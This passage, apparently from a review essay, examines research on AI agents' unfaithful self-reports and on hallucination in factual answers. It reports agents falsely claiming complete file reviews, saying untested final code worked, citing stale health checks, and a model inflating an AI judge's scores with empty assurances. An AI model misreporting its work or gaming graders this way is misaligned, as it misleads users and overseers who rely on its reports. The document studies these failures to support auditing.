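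These figures also show that a claim of full review was weak evidence that an agent had opened all its files. Even if every agent that opened them all had said so, the claim would have been true 366 times and false 409 times. Its likelihood ratio is at most 1 / 0.528, or about 1.9, compared with 10 for the programmer's tests in the earlier example.

The measure is also lenient, because it counts a review as complete if the agent opened every file, even if it didn't read every line. Of the runs that opened every file, 17.8 per cent read less than half of the lines. In one review that counted as complete, GPT-5.6-sol told the user that it had read all 240 proofs when it had seen 57 per cent of their lines. False claims to have read everything in full were therefore probably more common than the headline figure.

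### The defects they missed

Smyth and colleagues had planted between one and four defects in each set of files. The defects included a billing service that stored full card numbers, a fraud alarm whose automatic response was switched off, and a backup job that reported success although it had been failing for weeks. Before running any agents, the researchers listed the exact lines that someone would have to read to find each defect.

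| What the agent did | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Left the gap unmentioned | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Falsely claimed a full review | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Admitted the gap | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

The agents that admitted gaps in their reviews missed the most defects, partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where defects were hard to find. The figure therefore reflects the task as well as the agents. The comparison between false claims and complete reviews has the same weakness because it also combines all five tasks. Still, an agent's candour about its review was clearly no sign that the review was thorough.

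An admission is more useful to the reader, though. Claude Opus 5 found two of the three faulty proofs and told its user that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and that the main gap was 113 unread proofs in one folder. The user knew where to look for more faults, whereas someone who is falsely told that the review was complete has no reason to look. Of the 1,702 defects that agents missed across all the runs, 993 (58 per cent) were in runs with misleading reports.

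Agents reported 83.2 per cent of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 1.8 per cent when they hadn't, so reading was nearly always necessary but not always enough. In a separate exercise, the researchers asked a model to sign off a single faulty proof. When it did, it often restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change. It also wrote that every step had a justification, although the file gave one for every step except the faulty one.

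Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking what was on the page. If they are right, this is a serious problem for anyone auditing transcripts, because the model had opened the file and a report that it had done so would be true. An auditor would have to read the proof to discover that the model had not checked it.

### Limits of the benchmark

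Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the tasks long and tedious. They report that simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying their rates to agents' work in general. Running a task 20 times shows how much an agent varies on that task, but gives little evidence of how it would do on others. They also refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

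The use of an AI judge is less worrying here because it only had to decide what the agent had said about its coverage, not what the agent had read. The researchers had it judge each of the 774 reports eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1 per cent of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report had claimed full coverage or only failed to mention a gap, and the report is misleading in either case. However, consistent verdicts can still be wrong, and the judge came from the company that made three of the models it was judging.

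Comparisons between models are less reliable. Each commercial model ran in its own developer's software, with that developer's instructions, so the table ranks combinations of model and software. The company hosting a model may also affect the results. DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed 61 per cent of the defects on one provider's computers and 42 per cent on another's.

A model might also recognise that it was taking a test. Smyth and colleagues tried to prevent this by avoiding test-like wording. They point out that if models overclaim more when they think nobody is watching, the true rates are even higher than the measured ones.

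### Reports from real projects

Yang and colleagues sampled 435 reports from agents working for real developers. They started from 500 randomly chosen sessions in a public collection and took at most one report from each. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool results that came before it, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24 per cent of the reports and three or more in 13.10 per cent.

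A claim counted as faithful only if the records supported everything it covered, including the conditions and the version of the work it described. An unfaithful claim could go beyond the records and still be true, so 37.24 per cent is not the share of reports containing a falsehood.

The rule that a missing test does not by itself make a claim unfaithful is sensible, because some claims need no test. An agent that changes a button's colour setting from red to blue has good grounds for saying that it changed the setting, even if it never looks at the button. But under this rule, annotators must decide how much support each claim needed.

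The clearest unfaithful claims often followed a real check of the wrong thing. In one case, a user's plugin (an add-on for another program) was hanging when it started. The agent rebuilt the plugin, tested it in isolation with a stand-in for the program it had to connect to, and saw it start in 19 milliseconds. The agent then assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging. The user tried it immediately, and it hung again. The test would have passed whether or not the plugin could start inside the real program, so it did not check the agent's claim.

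Another agent uploaded a fix to a live service and reported that the service was "deployed and healthy". The health result was real, but it came from an older version, and the new one had not started. A third agent ran a tool that looks for errors in code and filtered the output down to a line showing that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported that everything was clean, but that line can appear alongside error messages, and a later check found an error.

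Yang and colleagues caught these agents by asking what each check could establish. An auditor who asked only whether the agents had run a check would have cleared all of them. Yang and colleagues' method takes more judgement than counting unopened files, but it also covers claims about the world, which OverclaimBench does not test.

Yang and colleagues examined 395 challenged claims that the agents had disowned, and classified 339 of them. They left the other 56 (14 per cent of the total) unclassified because they could not establish the state of the work from the records. They were right not to rely on the admissions alone, since agents' accounts of their own conduct are unreliable. Even a fairly full record, then, can leave an auditor unable to say what was wrong with a claim that the agent has disowned.

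Yang and colleagues drew these challenged claims from the sessions Tang and colleagues had studied. They note that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the problems developers raised in those sessions. The share would also grow if other problems became less common, so agents may not have misreported their work more often.

When a user challenged a false or unsupported claim, resolving the issue typically took three further messages from the user and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time. In a tenth of cases, the agent time exceeded 32 minutes. These times exclude the time between the agent's answer and the user's next message, when the user may have been doing most of the work.

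### An automatic detector

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives the report and the record of everything that happened before the report, picks out the claims that can be checked, and compares them with the record. They based its instructions on the faults they had found in the challenged claims, such as overstated success and results that belonged to a different version. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

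The test covered 2,356 claims. The published rates imply that 484 of these were unfaithful and 1,872 faithful, which gives the following counts.

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged (of 484) | 421 | 289 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged (of 1,872) | 42 | 78 |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

(Macro-F1 averages how well a method does on faithful and on unfaithful claims, so a method can't score well just by accepting everything.)

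About 91 per cent of the claims that FaithDetector flagged were unfaithful. This share is high partly because about one in five of all the claims were unfaithful. If only 1 in 100 were unfaithful and the detector made errors at the same rates, only about 28 per cent of the claims it flagged would be unfaithful.

Some of FaithDetector's mistakes came from requiring too much evidence. In one session, an agent installed software packages with a command that normally creates a file listing them. The file had not existed before, and the command succeeded. The agent reported that the command had created the file, and the annotators accepted this. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not checked that the file existed. A person who knew the command would probably agree with the annotators, though the agent could have checked in a second.

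Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotations may contain some of the same errors as the detector, which would inflate its score. The sessions also came from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their records, and nobody knows whether the detector would do as well inside a company.

### Code that never ran in its final form

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents, such as one that translates scientific papers or one that repairs bugs. In ten of the tasks, the coding agent began with an empty folder, a written requirement and two example cases. Afterwards, the researchers tested the agent it had built on six cases the coding agent had not seen. They also compared the coding agent's final report with its transcript, the files it had delivered and the feedback it had received while working.

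Five models attempted these tasks, and 42 of the 50 runs ended with a final report. The agent claimed to have completed the job in 23 of the reports, and the record contradicted six of those 23. It contradicted none of the 19 reports in which the agent admitted falling short.

In four of the six false reports, the agent said that code worked when it had never run the final version. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that the main program of its bug-repair agent produced the required output for both example cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. It may have tested an earlier version properly, like a programmer who sees the tests pass, edits the code, and then says that the tests pass without rerunning them.

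The other two false reports contradicted feedback that the agent had already received. Qwen3.6 reported that its web-research agent was complete and validated, and that every citation led to its source. One round earlier, the evaluator had given it 5 points out of 100 on both example cases and found no matching citations.

Wang and colleagues found six false reports out of 42, but they counted a report as false only if the record contradicted it. If an agent had reported only on its own testing, they did not hold its product's failure on the unseen cases against it. Over the 50 runs, the products scored an average of 11.2 out of 100 on those cases, and 20 scored zero. Many of the coding agents had far too little evidence for thinking that their products would work, and an auditor comparing reports with transcripts will catch this only by also asking how much evidence each claim needed.

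One of Qwen3.6's other products shows how much an auditor could miss. The product was meant to answer questions about databases, and by the end of development it scored 96 on the two example cases by recognising phrases from them and running queries written specially for them. It failed all six unseen cases, five of them within a hundredth of a second. If Qwen3.6 had reported the score of 96, an auditor would have found nothing in the record to contradict it.

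In another ten tasks, the coding agents added features to existing products, including some that could report on their own work. The researchers compared the finished products' reports with their logs and found at least one contradiction in 13 of the 33 runs that delivered anything. One product described a change as "applied exactly once", but its log showed that it had not applied the change locally.

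AI models proposed the labels for these audits, and Wang and colleagues then reviewed the labels. Most results come from one attempt by each model at each task, so the difference between six false reports and, say, nine could easily be due to chance.

### System cards and subagents

AI companies have started to look for such claims themselves and publish the results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and the card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviour OpenAI found in coding work. The companies can use internal records that outsiders don't have, but they also choose what to count and publish.

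Smyth and colleagues also quote Anthropic acknowledging that Claude Opus 5 may pass on claims from subagents to users without verifying them. This is not always a fault, because people may repeat what a reliable colleague has told them, and an agent that had to redo all its subagents' work would gain nothing by using them. It becomes a fault when the agent presents the claim as something it has established itself.

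In one of the server reviews, Claude Fable 5 told the user which parts it had read and which it had delegated, and said it had then verified the subagent's main findings. This let the user see who had done the work behind each finding. OverclaimBench gives no credit for this, because it treats the subagents' reading as the main agent's own. For the same reason, it wouldn't penalise an agent that relayed a subagent's false findings, as long as the subagent had opened the files.

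Delegation did lead to more thorough reviews. In a further 1,200 runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues told agents either to use subagents or to do all the work themselves. Agents told to delegate opened 97.3 per cent of the files on average and found 69.6 per cent of the defects, compared with 86.9 per cent and 49.9 per cent for those working alone.

When an agent left files unopened, however, its report was more likely to mislead the user if it had delegated (93.8 per cent of such reports, up from 80.7 per cent without delegation). Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents do not improve honesty. A user would still have been better off with delegation, because far fewer reviews were incomplete. Across all runs, misleading reports fell from 46 per cent to about 31 per cent.

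### Deceit or poor tracking

Claude Sonnet 5 claimed to have read 240 proofs after opening one of them. Smyth and colleagues don't call this a lie, though it looks like one, because their definition doesn't require them to establish intent and the innocent explanations are hard to rule out.

Losing count could explain some of the false claims, but probably not most of them. If it did, we would expect most to come from agents that had nearly finished and had overlooked a few files, but agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Claude Opus 5's precise account of its 74 proofs also shows that a model can sometimes keep track of a long job.

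This makes an honest miscount unlikely as a general explanation, but deceit isn't the only alternative. An agent that simply wrote the usual closing sentence would also make false claims at about the same rate regardless of how much it had read.

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways in which training could produce such an agent. The people or programs grading the model may be unable to tell a finished review from a convincing claim to have finished, so training rewards the claim. Or the training tasks may have been so short that the model always completed them. On such tasks, a model that had learned to finish its work would behave the same as one that had learned to say it had finished, and the two would differ only on a job tedious enough to abandon. They did not test either explanation.

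The false reports in *AgentSWE* are just as hard to interpret. In some tasks, the coding agent produced several versions and the benchmark delivered whichever had scored best on the example cases. GPT-5.5's final report on one of these tasks described improvements to how its program handled files. Those improvements were in its fourth version, but the benchmark delivered the third, which had none of them. Comparing the files proves that the report misdescribed the delivered program, but the agent may only have been describing its latest work without checking which version would be used.

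### Training agents to pass the comparison

An auditor can make these comparisons without knowing what a model believes, so the results could be used to train models. OpenAI has tried something similar. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. To correct this, OpenAI trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure.

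OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models after introducing this remedy. When these models left files unopened in OverclaimBench, they claimed a full review 48.4 per cent of the time and were misleading 93.6 per cent of the time, which was worse than any other company's models.

The remedy may still have helped, since nobody has tested a version of GPT-5.6 trained without it, which might have done even worse. The remedy also dealt with a different situation. It trained the model to report obstacles such as a broken tool or a missing file, but an agent that has read 136 of 221 modules has no obstacle to report, because nothing stops it from reading the rest. Smyth and colleagues doubt that any narrow correction will be enough, because a model faces pressure to appear finished throughout its later training.

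They recommend comparing the final report with the full transcript when judging whether training has worked. If developers also reward models for doing well in this comparison, much will depend on what it measures. A model rewarded for opening every file could search for a common word and get one line from each. Under OverclaimBench's measure, that would count as opening them all, and the model could truthfully say it had done so. The agent that tested its plugin with a stand-in program would have satisfied a rule that demanded a test before every claim of success.

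Telling agents to test more thoroughly may not help much either. In two of their tasks, Wang and colleagues told the coding agent to write its own varied test cases, run its product on them and fix what failed. The average score on unseen cases rose from 39.2 to 48.9 for translating papers and from 29.6 to 31.2 for making presentations. The agent made three attempts under each condition, and the improvement in translation was within the normal variation between attempts.

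Developers who only penalise false claims may also teach models to write vague reports, since a vague report avoids the penalty. One agent that Yang and colleagues studied said it had updated seven places in a program when it had missed one. A good correction would name the missed place, but a model that had learned only to avoid false claims might stop mentioning any of the seven. Yang and colleagues propose testing for this by giving an evaluator three reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. The evaluator should give the work the same mark each time and prefer the accurate report.

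They also warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it. FaithDetector missed 63 of the 484 unfaithful claims, and training could favour whatever those 63 had in common. In the Qwen-AgentWorld project, a model meant to predict the results of an agent's actions learned to add assurances of success, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making its predictions more accurate.

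The comparison is also useless if the agent can alter the record, so the software that runs the agent should write the record and prevent the agent from changing it.

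## Factual answers from memory and from cited sources

A model that answers a question from memory makes no tool calls, so its transcript contains nothing to compare the answer with. An auditor who treated every such answer as unchecked would have to object when a model names Paris as the capital of France, which nobody needs to look up. But if she accepted them all, she couldn't object when a model invents a birthday.

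The wording doesn't help her tell them apart. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three separate attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though his birthday is in the autumn.

### Support from training

A model's support for an answer from memory is whatever its training text contained on the subject. Melchior's sensitivity condition carries over to this case fairly well. If Albert Einstein had been born on a different day, a great many documents would give that day, and a model trained on them would probably give it too. If Kalai had been born on a different day, DeepSeek-V3's guesses would presumably have been much the same. An unchecked assertion from memory is therefore a flat answer to a question that training did not equip the model to answer. (A model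 with a search tool may owe the user a search even when its memory is good, for instance if the question is about the dose of a drug.)

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will be in this position. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the share that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how many others don't appear at all. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, they expect a model trained only to predict text to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training can teach the model to decline such questions. A program that had a list of stored answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, or state a plausible falsehood.

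An outside auditor rarely has the training text, so she can't count how often a fact appears in it. She has to infer how much support the model has for the fact from its behaviour.

### Asking the same question again

Suppose a model gives 100 answers without hedging. The auditor asks each question again in a new conversation, and 40 of the answers change. If each question has only one right answer, at most one answer in each of those 40 pairs is right. The model produced both answers in the same way, so on average at most 20 of the 40 original answers are right.

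The auditor can object to all 40 answers, including any that were right, because the model could just as easily have answered differently. Repeating questions is therefore one of the few ways to detect lucky guesses, and it doesn't require her to know any of the correct answers.

The 60 answers that stayed the same are harder to judge. A model that is equally likely to give either of two answers will repeat itself half the time. If all 40 changes came from questions like that, there were probably about 80 such questions, and about 40 of the 60 stable answers were guesses too. Asking each question five times would expose most of these guesses, since the model would give the same answer every time to only about 5 of the 80. When a model is guessing among hundreds of possibilities, as with birthdays, asking twice is nearly enough.

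Asking a model the same question repeatedly will not expose an error it has learned thoroughly. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models can reproduce familiar human misconceptions, so a wrong answer need not be a random guess. Agreement measures how consistent a model's answers are, and a model can repeat a popular myth as consistently as a fact. Semantic entropy, an established method, groups answers by meaning before measuring agreement, so "12 March" and "the twelfth of March" don't count as a disagreement. It is meant to detect arbitrary errors, not misconceptions.

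The peer-reviewed version of Kalai's paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026), includes a test of this method. In February 2026, the researchers put 4,326 short factual questions to four models. They had each model answer each question twice, judge whether its two answers were consistent, and decline to answer if they weren't. The figures below, calculated from the published scores, are percentages of all questions, except in the last column.

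| Model | Right, without the test | Wrong, without the test | Right, with it | Wrong, with it | Errors among answers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 | 25 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 | 37 |

The test removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but many wrong answers passed it. A right answer was about 2.7 times as likely to pass as a wrong one for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, 2.3 times for Grok 4 and 1.4 times for Claude Opus 4.5. The ratio was 10 for the programmer's tests in the earlier example. Claude Opus 4.5 may have had the lowest ratio because it had already declined a third of the questions without the test, perhaps including many on which it would have wavered.

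If a model changes its answer, that is good evidence that it had little support for it, but a stable answer is only weak evidence that it had enough. An auditor looking for unchecked assertions would therefore count conflicting answers against a model, whereas the MASK benchmark scores them in the model's favor, as a sign that it has no belief.

### What calibration measures

Measuring calibration requires knowing the correct answers, and it describes a set of answers rather than any single one. DeVilling's imagined model, for example, was perfectly calibrated over its 50 answers, but that didn't show which of them were wrong.

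A well-calibrated model can still make many errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives the example of a model that is always wrong and always reports zero confidence, which makes it perfectly calibrated. If the model were always right and still reported zero confidence, its calibration would be the worst possible.

Training can also damage calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities the model gave to the four options closely matched its accuracy after it had learned to predict text, but matched it less closely after reinforcement learning.

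### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model can only gain by guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave a little, but under its instructions "I don't know" might still score lower than a helpful answer containing false statements. Developers choose and tune models partly by such scores, so they may unintentionally select for guessing.

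The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and marking it accordingly. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when this is more than 0. Multiplying through by 1 − t gives

p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t

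which simplifies to p > t.

For t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2 at one point by mistake, and the Nature version has 3.) A model that is 80 per cent likely to be right can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points for answering. At 60 per cent it can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should decline. Over 100 questions at 60 per cent, a model that always guesses will score about −60 under this rule and 60 under ordinary marking, while a model that always declines will score 0 under both.

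The rule still scores each answer by whether it is true, so a lucky guess gets the full point. It makes guessing a bad policy for a model that can accurately estimate its chance of being right, but it does not show which answers were guesses.

Stating the rule in the question also shows whether a model can follow it. In the Nature experiment, models declined more often when told that errors carried larger penalties. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero when they answered without the agreement test, which is worse than if they had said "I don't know" every time.

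### Results on a test that penalises errors

Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, runs a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. This is Kalai's rule with t = 0.5. When Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), only three leading models scored above zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39 per cent, but their hallucination rates were 81 and 64 per cent respectively. Of the questions a model doesn't get right, this rate is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining or giving a partial answer.

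Models have improved a good deal since then. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's accuracy was 4 points higher, so the drop was not simply due to the model declining more questions.

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version launched in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led at the start of November with a net score of 54. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46, though Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy. The published figures are enough to work out roughly how Carbon and Fable 5.1 got their scores and what the same answers would have earned under other penalties.

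| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly answered | 37% | 10% |
| Score with no penalty | 59 | 68 |
| Score when an error costs 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score when an error costs 3 | 45 | 2 |

(Rounding makes the first column of percentages add up to 101.)

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but Carbon is better for a user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one. The last row is hypothetical, since Fable 5.1 might have declined more questions if its prompt had included a 3-point penalty for errors. The pattern was similar in April 2026, when Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, at 57 per cent, but third on the net score, at 20, which means that it got about 37 per cent of the questions wrong.

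The hallucination rate is misleading when quoted alone, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model with little factual knowledge.

### Saying "I don't know"

Questions about things that don't exist test whether a model can decline to answer, since no training text could support an answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about invented terms and entities. The models hallucinated 33.4 per cent of the time when asked what the thing meant, and 16.2 per cent when asked whether it existed.

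The gap suggests that a model can often recognise an invented term if someone asks, but will still explain what it means if nobody does. This is probably the closest a model working from memory comes to skipping a check it could have made. Such an answer would be negligent by the feasibility test in *Truthful AI*, because the system already had the information to recognise the problem.

Hallucination rates differed widely between models, with Gemma 3 at 73.3 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B at 7.3 per cent. But models that more often declined to answer questions about invented terms also tended to decline more often on real ones, so a low rate may partly reflect a general reluctance to answer.

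*KGHaluBench* (2026) compared two models that were each right in 38.8 per cent of cases. Gemma-2-9B was wrong in 58.67 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B in 30 per cent, because Llama declined far more of the questions it would otherwise have got wrong. Other models declined about half of the questions (55.93 per cent for GPT-oss-20B, 49.67 for GPT-5-Mini and 49.40 for Claude Sonnet 4). The paper describes these rates as excessive and recommends that a model that declines should at least tell the user where to find the answer.

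Whether half is excessive depends on what the model would have said instead. In the Nature experiment, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2 per cent of the questions, got 16.0 per cent right and got 20.8 per cent wrong. When the researchers told it always to make its best guess, it declined almost none, and the share of right answers rose by 5.8 points and the share of wrong ones by 55.9. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, so declining those questions had been sensible. Without any such instruction, OpenAI's o4-mini declined only 2.6 per cent of the questions and got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong, so a ranking by accuracy would put it above GPT-5-mini.

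A model can also avoid unchecked assertions by hedging every answer instead of declining to answer, but its hedges are then as uninformative as those of a speaker who says "I think" before every claim.

### Answers with citations

When a model searches the web and links each sentence to a page, the citation is partly a claim about the model's own work, because it implies that the sentence came from that page. A reader can check the connection by opening the page and looking for everything the sentence says, including its dates, amounts and conditions.

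Suppose an answer states that a company's sales rose by 12 per cent, and the linked page gives that figure for Europe only. Total sales may also have risen by 12 per cent, but the page doesn't show that. The sentence is an unchecked assertion despite the link, and a reader can discover this without knowing how much total sales rose.

In the opposite case, a sentence matches the page it cites, but the page is wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* cites a distinction between factuality errors, which conflict with what is true, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the material supplied to the model. Comparing a sentence with its source finds only faithfulness errors. A model that accurately repeats a reputable but mistaken page is in the same position as the misled tester.

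The comparison also misses omissions. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, published in May 2026, describes a Yale study in which medical students used AI-generated drafts to revise their clinical notes. The drafts often left out important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted. Every sentence in such a draft could still be faithful to the consultation.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that search reduces hallucination, but point out that ordinary marking still rewards a guess whenever the search fails. One remedy is to mark whether the sources support the answer, as well as the answer itself. Artificial Analysis does this in its version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. The benchmark has 120 tasks, and graders compare each piece of work with the documents supplied for the task. Work gets no credit if it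 contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

Outside a benchmark, someone has to open the links to check a cited answer. Axios reports that users miss false citations that look plausible, as did lawyers who cited invented cases in court filings. It also cites a March 2026 study of service workers who failed to validate AI-generated content, mainly because they weren't paying attention to the errors.

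### Searches that stop too early

A page can fully support a sentence and still be poor evidence for it, depending on how the agent found the page. Suppose an agent already has an answer in mind and looks for a page that agrees. Each page on the subject has a 60 per cent chance of agreeing if the answer is right and a 10 per cent chance if it is wrong. If the agent opens one page and it agrees, the likelihood ratio in favour of the answer is 6.

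Now suppose the system may open up to ten pages and stops at the first that agrees with its answer. If the answer is right, it will almost certainly find one. If the answer is wrong, the chance of finding one is still 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The ratio falls to about 1.5. The reader gets the same sentence and the same link in both cases, and any check that the page supports the sentence will pass.

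A record of the search would let the reader recover what the link leaves out. If the first page agreed, the ratio is 6. If the agent had to open three pages to find one that agreed, it is about 1.2, and if it had to open four, it is about 0.5, which counts against the answer. (These figures assume that the pages are independent. Pages that copy one another would make the evidence weaker still.)

Some claims can be supported only by a thorough search. For example, no single page can show that no clinical trial has tested a treatment. An agent that reports this needs to have run a search that would probably have found such a trial, and an agent that gave up after two queries hasn't done so. OverclaimBench had a complete list of files to compare with the ones an agent opened. The web has no such list, so an auditor would have to judge whether the agent's queries were good enough.

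### Recording where an answer came from

A system could tell users whether each statement came from memory or from a document, and word it accordingly. Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, built software that did this for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. For each claim, the software recorded whether it came from the model's memory, a stored document, an inference or the user. Fixed rules then combined this record with a confidence estimate to decide whether the system would assert the claim, hedge it or decline to answer. The software never asserted an inferred claim outright, however high the confidence estimate.

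The test used 60 facts about countries and 120 simulated conversations. Compared with a version that asserted everything, the full system cut confidently stated falsehoods from 8.7 to 1.8 per cent. It also answered less often, 83.3 per cent of the time instead of 92.5.

The system failed four of the seven checks Cochinescu had set in advance. Two of those four required its wording to match its accuracy more closely than did the wording of versions that always asserted or always hedged. The version that always asserted looked almost perfectly calibrated, even though it didn't distinguish any claim from any other, because about 90 per cent of its statements were right and the scoring treated a flat assertion as 90 per cent confidence. The full system lost marks for excessive caution. The scoring treated its stronger hedges as 60 per cent confidence, but 96.8 per cent of those statements were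 right, because the rules had made it hedge inferences that were nearly always correct.

Another check required a version with no memory of its earlier answers to contradict itself at least 3 percentage points more often than the versions with that memory, but the difference was 2.9 points. Cochinescu had set the model to choose the most likely next word every time, so it usually repeated itself exactly. An auditor who asked such a system the same question twice would learn almost nothing from getting the same answer.

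The remaining failure is the one most relevant to provenance. Recording where claims came from should have reduced confident falsehoods by at least 2 percentage points compared with using confidence alone, but it reduced them by only 1.2.

The confidence estimates mattered more. After the planned checks, Cochinescu measured how often a right claim received stronger wording than a wrong one, counting ties as half, so that 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.66 when the system used agreement among repeated answers and 0.41 when it used the probabilities the model gave to its own words. For example, the model named an out-of-date capital with an average probability of 0.94. But the conversations kept reusing the same 60 facts, and after allowing for this, neither score is clearly different from chance. A follow-up that used only agreement met its two main criteria in the original analysis, but it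 had the same weakness. The study is better evidence of how hard such a system is to test than of whether one would work with a larger model.

### Judging an answer without the transcript

A reader who has only a cited answer can establish that a page does not support a sentence. This has an advantage over trying to prove deceit, because she doesn't need to know what the model believed or wanted. But she can't tell whether the model opened the page before writing the sentence or found the link afterwards, or how many other pages it passed over.

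To assess an answer from memory, an assessor needs access to the model as well as the answer, because she has to ask it the same question several times. The result may not apply to the original answer if the company has since changed the model. If the answers vary, she has good grounds for saying that the original should have been qualified. If they don't, she has only the model's record on similar questions, which is evidence about its habits and not about this answer.

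Companies could close part of the gap for searches by publishing, beside each answer, the list of pages their systems opened. The systems already record these pages in order, so readers could see whether the cited page was the first one opened or the tenth. Models keep no comparable record of which training documents led to an answer from memory.
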